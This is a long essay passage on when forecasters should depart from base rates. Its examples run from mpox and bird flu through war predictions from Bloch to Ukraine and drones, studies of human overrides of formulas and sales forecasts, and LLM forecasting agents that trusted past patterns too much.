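Mpox, a relative of smallpox, had caused mostly small outbreaks in Africa before 2022, when it began spreading around the world, mainly through sex between men. In late May 2022 a WHO expert said the agency was not worried about a global pandemic. WHO declared an international emergency two months later, and by May 2023 countries had reported about 87,000 cases. Earlier outbreaks were a poor guide to how far the disease would spread, but people who feared another COVID-19 were also wrong, since only about 140 of those patients had died.

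A second emergency followed in August 2024, over a strain called clade I that had been deadlier in Africa. WHO ended it in September 2025, but *Mpox after the emergency* (Sanicas, 2026) describes continuing transmission. Eleven African countries recorded 1,153 confirmed cases and seven deaths in six weeks of July and August 2026, according to allAfrica's *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks* (2026). Reporting delays and weaker surveillance may have left more cases and deaths uncounted. In Europe, ECDC's *Surveillance of mpox in the European Union/European Economic Area (EU/EEA)* (2026) reports 1,083 clade I cases, none fatal, in the year to July. Warnings that the strain would spread beyond Africa were correct, but its African death rate was a poor guide to Europe, where patients differ and hospitals are better equipped.

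H5N1 returned to the news in 2024, when American dairy cows caught it. That June, Redfield, by then the former CDC director, said that a bird flu pandemic was a question of when, not if, and suggested that it could kill 25 to 50 percent of those infected. He gave no date, so nobody can prove his prediction of a pandemic wrong. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) lists 75 American cases since 2024, three of them fatal (4 percent), as of 23 November. That share might change if the virus adapted to spread among people.

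Washington and Oregon reported the five most recent human cases of avian flu in October and November, according to the European health agency's update in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) reports that one of the patients was the first person known to have died after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Investigators have found no spread from person to person in the United States, and both CDC and WHO still rate the risk to the general public as low.

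H5N1 has infected people every few months since 2003 without causing a pandemic. This record is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. Even if the risk had been 12 percent every year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of 23 years in a row without a pandemic (0.88^23). Most of those years also came before the virus began spreading among dairy cows, which gives it new opportunities to adapt to mammals. Sustained spread between people would be much stronger evidence of a break from this pattern than more cases among farm workers.

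## War

Leaders choose to start wars, unlike epidemics, so a forecaster predicting whether a war will happen needs to know how much damage leaders think it would do, and they may be mistaken. Before 1914, two writers were largely right about how much damage a great European war would do, but many of their readers concluded that it would not happen.

### Bloch and Angell

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune in railways, published a six-volume study of future war in Russian in 1898. According to a review in The Spectator in November 1899, he calculated that the latest rifle was five times as deadly as the one French soldiers carried in 1870, and that the next would be forty times as effective. He thought soldiers facing such weapons would have to dig in. *The Great War* (2016), from the German Historical Institute London, summarizes his argument that defenders in deep trenches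 with barbed wire and machine guns would always have the advantage. He expected that neither army would be able to reach the other, and that hunger, bankruptcy and social collapse would decide who lost.

This is a good description of the Western Front in 1915. But the journalist W. T. Stead, who introduced the English edition, *Modern weapons and modern war* (Bloch, 1900), summarized its thesis as "there is no war to come", because war had already become impossible. Bloch accepted that armies might try to fight one, but thought the experience would teach them to give up the attempt for ever. Instead they kept attacking for four years. Bloch was right about the stalemate and partly right about the collapse, since the war brought down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. He was wrong that governments would stop when they saw the damage, and that defenders would always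 have the advantage. Armies learned to break through trenches in 1918, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks.

Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in his 1910 book *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer paid, because modern wealth consists largely of credit and trade, which an invading army destroys when it tries to seize them. Wyne's *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (2014) describes the standard criticism that Angell thought economic ties had made war impossible and that the outbreak of war in 1914 proved him wrong. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* (2024) corrects this by explaining that Angell called war irrational and blamed it on widespread false beliefs. He also knew that wars still happened, since he added an appendix about the First Balkan War to the book's fourth American edition.

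The First World War supported Angell's claim about costs. Big Think puts the war's cost at $208 billion, far more than the winners ever recovered. But the claim is too broad as a general law. In the 1990s, the political scientist Peter Liberman found that conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial countries, as Nazi Germany did from occupied Western Europe.

"War would be ruinous" implies "war will not happen" only if leaders recognize the danger and act on it every time. If they have a 90 percent chance of judging each crisis correctly, the chance that they misjudge at least one of ten crises is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Europe's great powers came through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans in the decade before 1914, and each peaceful ending made the next crisis look safer than it was.

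### What Britain expected from bombing

German air raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). In 1924 the British Air Staff estimated from the raids of 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, reports that by 1937 most senior officials in the civilian departments no longer knew where this number came from, but they used it to recalculate casualties whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of German bombing. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities.

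Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. In the chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss traces the error to both parts of the calculation, the tonnage dropped and the casualties per ton. Planners thought Germany might drop nearly 10,000 tons on London in two weeks, more than its aircraft dropped on the city in the entire war. They also assumed 50 casualties per ton, but the actual figure in night raids on large cities was 15 to 20.

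Shelters and evacuation explain some of the difference, so this was partly a self-defeating forecast, like the Ebola projection of 2014. But Titmuss also blames a lack of research and the uncritical use of data from a few old raids. When officials looked at newer evidence, they chose the raids on Barcelona in March 1938, which were among the deadliest of the Spanish Civil War. Forty-two tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, and the officials raised their multiplier to 72 casualties per ton.

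The forecasts were wrong about other consequences too. A committee of psychiatrists suggested three mental casualties for every physical one, which implied 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and similar conditions within six months. Nothing like that happened. But the government was unprepared for the number of people who lost their homes. Bombing drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed, and had made about 2.25 million homeless by June 1941.

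Precedent would have done no better here, even though the forecast looks like a simple case of false novelty. The two deadliest months of the Blitz, September and October 1940, killed about 13,000 people, so the forecast for 60 days was too high by a factor of about 45. Someone who expected the whole war to repeat the First World War's 1,413 air-raid deaths would have been too low by a factor of about 42. By 1945 Allied bombing had killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and several hundred thousand more in Japan. The British planners recognized a real danger but greatly overestimated what the German air force could do in 1940.

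### The revolution of the 1990s

Strategists use the phrase *revolution in military affairs* for a fundamental change in warfare that combines new technology with new ways of fighting and new organization. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who counted only ten since the 14th century, or about one every 60 years. People announce them more often than that. In 2004, the political scientist Stephen Biddle listed six premature announcements, concerning dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

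Many American officers thought another revolution in warfare had begun in 1991, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. They expected sensors, computers and guided bombs to let American commanders see the whole battlefield and dictate how wars went. They were right about battles against regular armies, as American troops showed again in 2003 by taking Baghdad in three weeks. But the historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), points out that the technology was little help in bringing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to a satisfactory end.

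Biddle doubted that technology alone had won even the battles of the 1991 Gulf War. He argued that American weapons were so destructive because Iraqi soldiers made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to warn of an attack. In his view, an army that spread out, used cover and moved under protective fire would have suffered far less, and new weapons mostly increase the losses of armies that fight badly.

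### Would Russia invade, and would Kyiv fall?

When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021, forecasters did much better at predicting whether it would invade than how long Ukraine would hold out.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 35 percent chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine on 12 December 2021. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the forecast rose to 52 percent in mid-January, 65 percent on 12 February and 89 percent on 22 February, two days before the invasion. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, fell from 0.42 to 0.01 over those ten weeks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) records that a separate crowd of 174 forecasters also finished at 89 percent.

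Most published experts thought a full-scale invasion of Ukraine unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, an article that reviews their forecasts, finds that they mostly reasoned that President Putin would not order an invasion because it would bring long fighting, sanctions and isolation. They were right about the costs, as Angell had been, but like his readers they concluded that the costs would prevent war. They underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks and his false confidence about how the war would go. The reviewers say they had made the same mistake.

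Some superforecasters also doubted at first that Russia would invade Ukraine. Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours (2022) that his first reaction was "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He changed his mind in February as Russia moved blood supplies and altered its rules for conscripts. These steps were useful evidence because they are more likely before a real attack than in a bluff, though a careful bluffer might take them too. De Neufville also wished he had used databases of past wars and invasions to establish a base rate, though he thought Ukraine's scale made it very different from earlier conflicts. Another forecaster, Clay Graubard, put the probability of an invasion at 62 percent around New Year and 88 percent by early February. He had followed the negotiations closely, and at the peak he spent eight or nine hours a day on this question.

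On the second question, almost everyone was too pessimistic about Ukraine. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* reports the top American general's warning to Congress in early February. On the first day of the war, Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90 percent, and four days later it was still at 69 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022). The same blog's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* show the forecast falling to 14 percent and then 2 percent. Kyiv held, so the 90 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

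Astral Codex Ten also noted that pundits who were right about whether Russia would invade tended to be wrong about whether it would win, and vice versa. The strategist Edward Luttwak said repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that Putin would not try. The Russian nationalist Anatoly Karlin expected an invasion and predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Both assumed that Putin understood his chances, which made it hard to foresee a failed invasion that its planners had expected to succeed.

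Several precedents made a quick Russian victory look likely:

- **Kabul, 2021.** The commentator Richard Hanania had correctly expected the Afghan government to fall. In Hanania (2022) he says that he probably overlearned from this success when he assumed that Ukraine, another country with American backing, would collapse as easily.
- **Crimea, 2014.** Russia took the peninsula almost without a fight. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, describes how Western politicians then went from dismissing the Russian army to thinking it formidable, although specialists warned that Crimea had not tested it in combat.
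- **Baghdad, 2003.** Strachan argues that Americans expected Russia to open with an overwhelming air campaign because that is how the United States had attacked Iraq.

The war in eastern Ukraine was a better comparison. The Ukrainian army had been fighting Russian-backed forces there since 2014 and, as Hanania later acknowledged, had done an adequate job. Counting the troops at the border would also have helped. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, but it had gathered only about 175,000 of them at the border, so the invading force was smaller than the army it was about to fight.

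Researchers still disagree about who was to blame. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, say that leading experts grossly overestimated Russia with remarkable certainty, and that their pessimism limited the weapons Ukraine received. Renz replies that specialists on the Russian military never agreed on a quick victory, and that politicians and pundits ignored their cautions. Unlike Metaculus, neither work scores forecasts fixed in advance. The Metaculus record shows that a crowd of practised amateurs made the mistake too.

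### Are drones a revolution?

By 2023 the front lines in Ukraine had hardened into trenches and minefields much like those Bloch described. That summer Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* that new technology had not revolutionized the war. Tank losses were enormous, but they had been in earlier wars too. At Amiens in August 1918, the British army began with more than 400 tanks and had only a handful fit to fight four days later. The same weapons had also produced very different results. Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres around Kharkiv within weeks in September 2022, when Russian defences there were thin, but its offensive the following summer failed against deep, well-prepared defences. Biddle concluded that an army's skill and preparation still mattered more than its equipment.

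Drones have since become far more common. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, an interview with military analyst Rob Lee, attributes 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in April that the changes in Ukraine, taken together, meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, and noted that Iranian drones had also recently caused trouble for American and Gulf forces. Kasapoğlu (2026), of the Hudson Institute, argues that constant surveillance and precise weapons have changed how armies move and wear each other down.

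Among the sceptics, Layton Mandle writes in the US Army War College's War Room that small piloted drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, mostly after mines or missiles have stopped them. This is compatible with the 80 percent figure, which counts people rather than vehicles. Fried, also at Hudson, calls drones a tactical revolution but doubts that they will dominate for long, because defences against them are improving quickly. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, borrow a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. Drones may likewise look unbeatable because the armies facing them can't coordinate an attack. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution also sees limits to how far drones can replace manoeuvre, according to *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, August 2026).

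Biddle's best evidence predates the period when drones caused most of the casualties, so it is weaker now than it was in 2023. Drones have already changed how soldiers die, but it is much less clear whether they have changed who wins. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl count new technology among the most important lessons of the war's third year, but they also report minimal territorial gains that year despite losses greater than any in Europe since the Second World War.

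Costly stalemates happened before drones, so they do not by themselves show that drones have changed who wins. A testable version of that claim would be that, before 2030, no attacker will repeat an advance like the one at Kharkiv against a defender well supplied with drones.

### Eighty years without a great-power war

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it was part of a much longer decline in violence, which he credited to democracy, trade, international organizations and a growing revulsion against war. He did not say that a great war had become impossible. The claim that such wars are now much rarer is a "this time is different" argument that nobody can yet settle.

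Suppose that wars of some kind arrive at random, once every *T* years on average. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about *t*/(*nT*) of containing a war, so the chance that none does is (1 − *t*/(*nT*))^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches:

P(no war in *t* years) = e^(−*t*/*T*)

| Average gap between wars (*T*) | Chance of 80 quiet years | Quiet years needed to bring the chance below 5% |
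|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.8% | 60 |
| 50 years | 20% | 150 |
| 100 years | 45% | 300 |
| 200 years | 67% | 600 |

How unusual the peace since 1945 looks depends on which wars one counts. Great powers fought each other in at least six wars between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the two world wars. At that rate, one every 22 years, the chance of 80 years without such a war would be about 2.5 percent. Counting Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought until 1953, barely changes the result. This supports Pinker, but less strongly than it seems, because people chose to study this period after noticing how quiet it was. Europe's great powers also avoided war with each other for 43 years before 1914.

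Wars on the scale of the world wars are rare. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb collected data on two thousand years of conflicts for *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), and estimated that those with at least 10 million victims came more than a century apart on average. At that rate, 80 years without one is unremarkable. Taleb adds that a long peace makes another of the largest conflicts neither more nor less likely. War deaths, like epidemic deaths, are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for a large share of the total, so a falling yearly average is little reassurance.

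The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter as large. Nineteen large wars began up to 1939, about one every six years, and five began from 1940 on, about one every thirteen. The slowdown could be chance, because if the 24 wars had arrived at a constant rate, there would have been about a 15 percent chance of five or fewer in the later period. Clauset's models, published in 2018, showed that the lower rate would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. The war in Ukraine, which began after his data end, is far above his threshold for a large war.

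Pinker and Clauset can both be right, because wars between great powers may have become rarer while large wars in general have not. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) acknowledges that different choices of conflict and measure can lead to opposite conclusions. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that do find a break around 1950, though others suggest 1965, 1910 or even the 1830s.

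In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states in a position to fight. He found no general decline over two centuries, although the rate fell after the Cold War. He also found that wars were as likely as ever to grow into very deadly ones. If he is right, the world has avoided a much larger war since 1945 partly by luck, because any of the smaller wars could have become one.

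A forecaster can update on the absence of a world war since 1945 without waiting until 2100 for statistical significance. Suppose world wars used to come every 50 years on average, and that something may have lengthened the gap to 500. Eighty years without one would have a 20 percent chance at the old rate and an 85 percent chance at the new one, a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. A forecaster who initially gave the new rate a 50 percent chance should now give it 81 percent, and one who began at 20 percent should now give it 51 percent. They should then put the chance of a world war in the next 50 years at about 20 percent and 36 percent, respectively. The peace is evidence that the rate has fallen, but even the more optimistic forecaster should still see a substantial risk.

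Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to start with a high probability. Leaders in 1914 could imagine a short, victorious war, but no leader can easily imagine winning a war in which the enemy can destroy his capital within an hour. Nuclear weapons therefore add what Bloch's argument lacked, a disaster that even a reckless or badly informed government can foresee. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war through crises over Berlin and Cuba that might well have started one in an earlier century.

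Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons explain most of the peace. Countries without them have attacked countries that had them, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Many countries without nuclear weapons have also stopped fighting their neighbours. Deterrence has come close to failing, notably during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Even if nuclear weapons made great wars rarer, they also made them potentially far deadlier. One war every 50 years that kills 50 million people has the same average death toll, a million a year, as one war every 500 years that kills 500 million. Under the second pattern, there would be an 85 percent chance of going 80 years without such a war.

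## Studies of forecasters who depart from the base rate

Researchers can measure how often forecasters gain by departing from the base rate where people make the same kind of forecast hundreds or thousands of times and somebody records both what a formula predicted and what a person predicted instead. Famous wars, epidemics and market crashes can't show how often such departures help.

### The broken leg

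In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Grove and Meehl (1996) retell the example in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. From a professor's age, job and past habits, the formula gives an 84 percent chance that he will go on Friday night. If we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick with 84 percent.

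The formula is a detailed form of the outside view because it uses how often similar people went to the cinema in the past. The broken leg is a reason to think this Friday is different, and Meehl thought such reasons were real. He also saw that although each kind of exception may be rare, there are many kinds, and together they could affect a lot of people.

Meehl worried that people would use the broken-leg example to justify much weaker exceptions. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. But a parole board that senses a prisoner has changed could be wrong about the change, and even a real change might not keep the prisoner from reoffending.

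An 84 percent chance that the professor will go out is odds of 5.25 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster should switch to predicting that he will stay home only if the new fact about him is more than 5.25 times as likely among people who stay home as among people who go out. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If he merely looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay home, the forecast should fall from 84 to 72 percent. That adjustment is worth making, but he will still probably go.

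### When people overrule a formula

Suppose that a psychologist and a formula both make yes-or-no predictions about the same patients. They disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the psychologist is right in a share *h* of those. Whenever one of them is right in a disagreement, the other is wrong, so:

psychologist's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *d* × (2*h* − 1)

The psychologist is more accurate than the formula overall only if more than half of the departures are right. If the psychologist departs from the formula in 20 percent of cases and is right in 40 percent of those, the psychologist's overall accuracy is four percentage points lower than the formula's.

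Researchers can judge departures from the base rate only by forecasters' overall accuracy. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula on questions such as diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and people were clearly better in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. In most of the studies, people had all the information used in the formula and more, which should have given them the advantage. More experience or training made little difference.

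Grove and Meehl concluded that most broken-leg exceptions must be mistakes. They then partly retracted this, because many disagreements with a formula arise not from exceptions but from people giving the ordinary facts the wrong weight, or weighing them differently from one day to the next. Some real exceptions could be right more often than not and still go unnoticed among these errors. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement, and recommended that people overrule a formula only occasionally, when the exception is very clear.

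Economists have since studied overrides directly. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They reported in 2023 that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10 percent did better. This suggests that some people can tell when a case is an exception, though a judge who feels sure of being one of them needs a record of past overrides to show it.

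### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

The largest body of direct evidence comes from companies that forecast sales of each product. Software projects future sales from past sales, and planners then adjust the forecast if they expect something unusual, such as a promotion. Each adjustment is a small claim that this time is different, and it can be checked against actual sales within weeks.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug maker, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the four companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

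Most of those 60,000 forecasts were weekly ones from the retailer that nobody had changed. An earlier version of the research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows that planners adjusted about 12,900 of some 66,000 forecasts, and the conclusions about adjustment depend on those. It gives these results for the three manufacturers:

| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
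|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| Average error, before and after | 29.1%, 39.6% | 46.9%, 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2%, 17.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% |

("Large" means bigger than the company's median change in that direction.)

Upward changes made the average error worse but the median error slightly better, because a minority of huge overestimates pulled up the average. Planners were often right that sales would be higher than the software predicted, but they typically raised the forecast roughly twice as much as they should have, from about 10 percent below actual sales to about 9 percent above. Downward changes were much better judged, and took the typical forecast from 14 percent too high to 2 percent too low.

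Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, estimate how much this optimism hurt accuracy. The manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have reduced it by more than 20 points. Such a ban would be impractical, since a company has to stock up before a promotion.

Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes did better because planners need courage to make one. Senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners wait for a good reason. Forecasters therefore shouldn't simply make their adjustments larger, because that wouldn't give them better reasons for adjusting.

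Planners made many small changes to forecasts without good reason. They often found explanations for random movements in sales, and some seemed to change numbers mainly to show they were doing their job. At one company, planners never gave the software sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested this claim that the whole business had changed.

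Upward changes to the retailer's forecasts raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is more than they expected to sell. They called both numbers forecasts and never said which they meant, so some of the apparent error came from scoring stock estimates against sales.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined data from six studies, covering about 147,000 forecasts. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, again did better than upward ones.

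They also looked at why planners changed forecasts. The best reason to overrule software is to have information it lacks, but they found only weak evidence that planners made good use of such information. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant things. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. An unusually bad month often has no lasting cause, so a planner who reacts to it may be adjusting for something that is already over.

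### The golden rule

In 2015, J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe proposed a "golden rule" for forecasters, which is to be conservative. They mean that a forecast should agree with everything known about the past and present. They derived 28 guidelines from the rule, including combining several forecasts, expecting trends to weaken when the situation is uncertain, and limiting subjective adjustments. Of the 105 papers they found that had tested such guidelines by experiment, 102 supported them. Ignoring a single guideline increased forecast errors by more than 40 percent on average.

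That large effect doesn't measure how predictions of a break turn out. Combining forecasts, for example, usually improves accuracy whether or not the forecasters expect the pattern to hold. The golden rule also has the same weakness as Templeton's, because two people who disagree about a break usually disagree about what the existing knowledge implies, and each can claim to be the conservative one.

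In 2009 Green, Armstrong and the astrophysicist Willie Soon argued that a no-change forecast was the right benchmark for global temperature. In data going back to 1850, no-change forecasts made 20 years ahead had missed by an average of only 0.18°C. By 2024, an exceptionally warm year, the world was about 0.7°C warmer than in 2008. They had chosen the most cautious-looking baseline, but most of the record they used came from before the rapid growth in carbon dioxide emissions, so its small errors were a poor guide to the years ahead. A forecast that extended the warming since the 1970s would have been closer.

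### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing political experts and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. For most questions, they estimated how likely it was that something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

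Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules. One gave each answer the same probability, another used base rates, and others assumed that recent trends would continue. As a group, the experts did about as well as the rule of equal probabilities, and worse than the rules that extended trends. Formal statistical models did better still. (Researchers have since used simple benchmarks to score a 2022 tournament that included questions on AI.)

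The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly when they made long-term forecasts in their own field. Those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did clearly better, but even they did not beat the statistical models.

In another experiment, Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures, such as the breakup of Canada, might come about. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to much more than 100 percent. The flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this mistake. The experiment is an unusually direct test of how people react to arguments that this time is different. The experts had learned nothing new about Canada, but a breakup seemed likelier to them once they could easily imagine how it might happen.

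Like the no-change forecasts of COVID-19 cases, a rule that extends the past can score well on average and still miss a sudden break such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Tetlock's results support starting from simple rules, but they don't show that relying on them alone is safe when a single miss would be catastrophic.

### An hour of training

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to a short training course or no training, then compared their scores on questions about elections, conflicts and economies.

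The course took less than an hour and taught people to start with the base rate in a reference class, which it called a comparison class. It also covered combining estimates, updating on news and reviewing past mistakes. According to a 2016 study by Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock that covered all four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent lower than untrained ones. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without training would score about 0.18 with it.

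Because the volunteers were assigned at random, the course probably caused the improvement. How much came from comparison classes is less clear, since everyone who took the course learned the other methods too. Participants could label their written explanations with the methods they had used, and forecasts labelled with comparison classes were more accurate than unlabelled ones. But people may find comparison classes most easily for questions that are already easy to forecast.

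In the first year, another group learned to imagine different scenarios for the future, which helped less than the course in probability and comparison classes. Neither course told people to stop at the base rate. The later version also asked them to consider surprises and the particular people in power, which a forecaster might do after finding the base rate.

### AI forecasters that trust the pattern too much

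Planners and pundits mostly depart from the base rate too readily, but some AI forecasters have stuck to it too closely. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes failed forecasts by agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

In the clearest case, the agent had to forecast whether the European Union would amend its sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme between 15 October and the end of 2025. The EU had already amended them in February, April, July and September that year. The agent gave a 95 percent chance of at least one more amendment, and gave 95 percent again when FutureSearch repeated the test. The next amendment came in March 2026, so each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90.

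The EU had been working toward a legal deadline in mid-October, and the September package was a complete overhaul made to meet it, which left little to amend. The agent had found all of this and had even noted that the package might reduce the need for further action. It dismissed the possibility because a pause would contradict "established patterns". The pattern was real, but it had come from the work toward the deadline, which the September package had completed.

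The agent also gave a 25 percent chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. No mayoral election since 2001 had reached that number, but those races had been uncompetitive, and the 2025 primary had drawn as many voters as recent general elections. About 2.2 million people voted, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.56.

A third failure shows that "the pattern" can mean different things. The Argentine peso had fallen 6.5 percent in five days, and the agent gave an 85 percent chance that the fall would reach 8 percent by the end of 2025. The governing side then did well in a midterm election, as the polls had suggested, and the peso rose about 10 percent the next day. It ended the period down about 5 percent. The agent had taken a few days of panic as the pattern and extended it, when a no-change forecast would have been right.

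FutureSearch chose these examples from the agents' failures, so they cannot show how often the agents make this mistake. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns a 95 percent probability to each of a thousand events will be wrong about fifty of them, and some of those errors will look foolish afterwards. FutureSearch says it has seen this mistake more often than the reverse, but gives no count.

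If AI models rely too much on patterns, telling them to use base rates could make their forecasts worse. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that all resolved in December of that year. One prompt asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events, then told it to adjust that figure for the particular case. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

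The two base-rate prompts reduced the Brier score by 0.016 and 0.019. The models' average scores were between about 0.21 and 0.23, so this was an improvement of roughly 7 to 9 percent, similar to the effect of the hour of training on people. But the improvement was statistically significant only in the simpler of two planned tests. In the main test, which allowed for differences between questions and models, the gains were smaller, at 0.011 and 0.014, and could have been due to chance. Adding other prompts to the base-rate ones did not produce a reliable gain either.

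A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning worsened accuracy by 0.025 to 0.030 and moved the forecasts further from 50 percent than any other prompt did. Perhaps the models made large updates on weak evidence, much as planners did before promotions. The result is not evidence against Bayes' rule, which gives bad answers when the likelihood ratios are bad.

Many of Schoenegger and colleagues' questions were about whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later, and such questions rarely involve a broken pattern. They therefore tested whether base rates help with routine forecasts. They did not test whether a model can recognize when the cause of a pattern has disappeared, which the agents in FutureSearch's examples failed to do. Newer models may also behave differently.

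### From sales figures to historic breaks

A planner who predicts next month's sales of washing powder can check the result in a few weeks and try again, but someone who predicts a world war or an industrial revolution gets no second attempt and may die before the outcome is known.

Probabilities apply to single events. Grove and Meehl use an example to answer the objection that statistics are useless for a unique event. A prisoner must choose one of two revolvers, point it at his own head and fire once. One revolver has five bullets in its six chambers, and the other has one. The choice clearly matters, even though he will never repeat the experiment. Unlike the prisoner, someone forecasting a historic break usually doesn't know the odds.

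The lack of feedback probably makes people's judgment worse, though feedback alone does not fix the problem. Fildes and colleagues found that when planners raised a forecast after changing the previous one in the wrong direction, the increase was also in the wrong direction 43 percent of the time. None of the four companies kept effective records of why planners made their changes, so the planners had little chance to learn which reasons were good.

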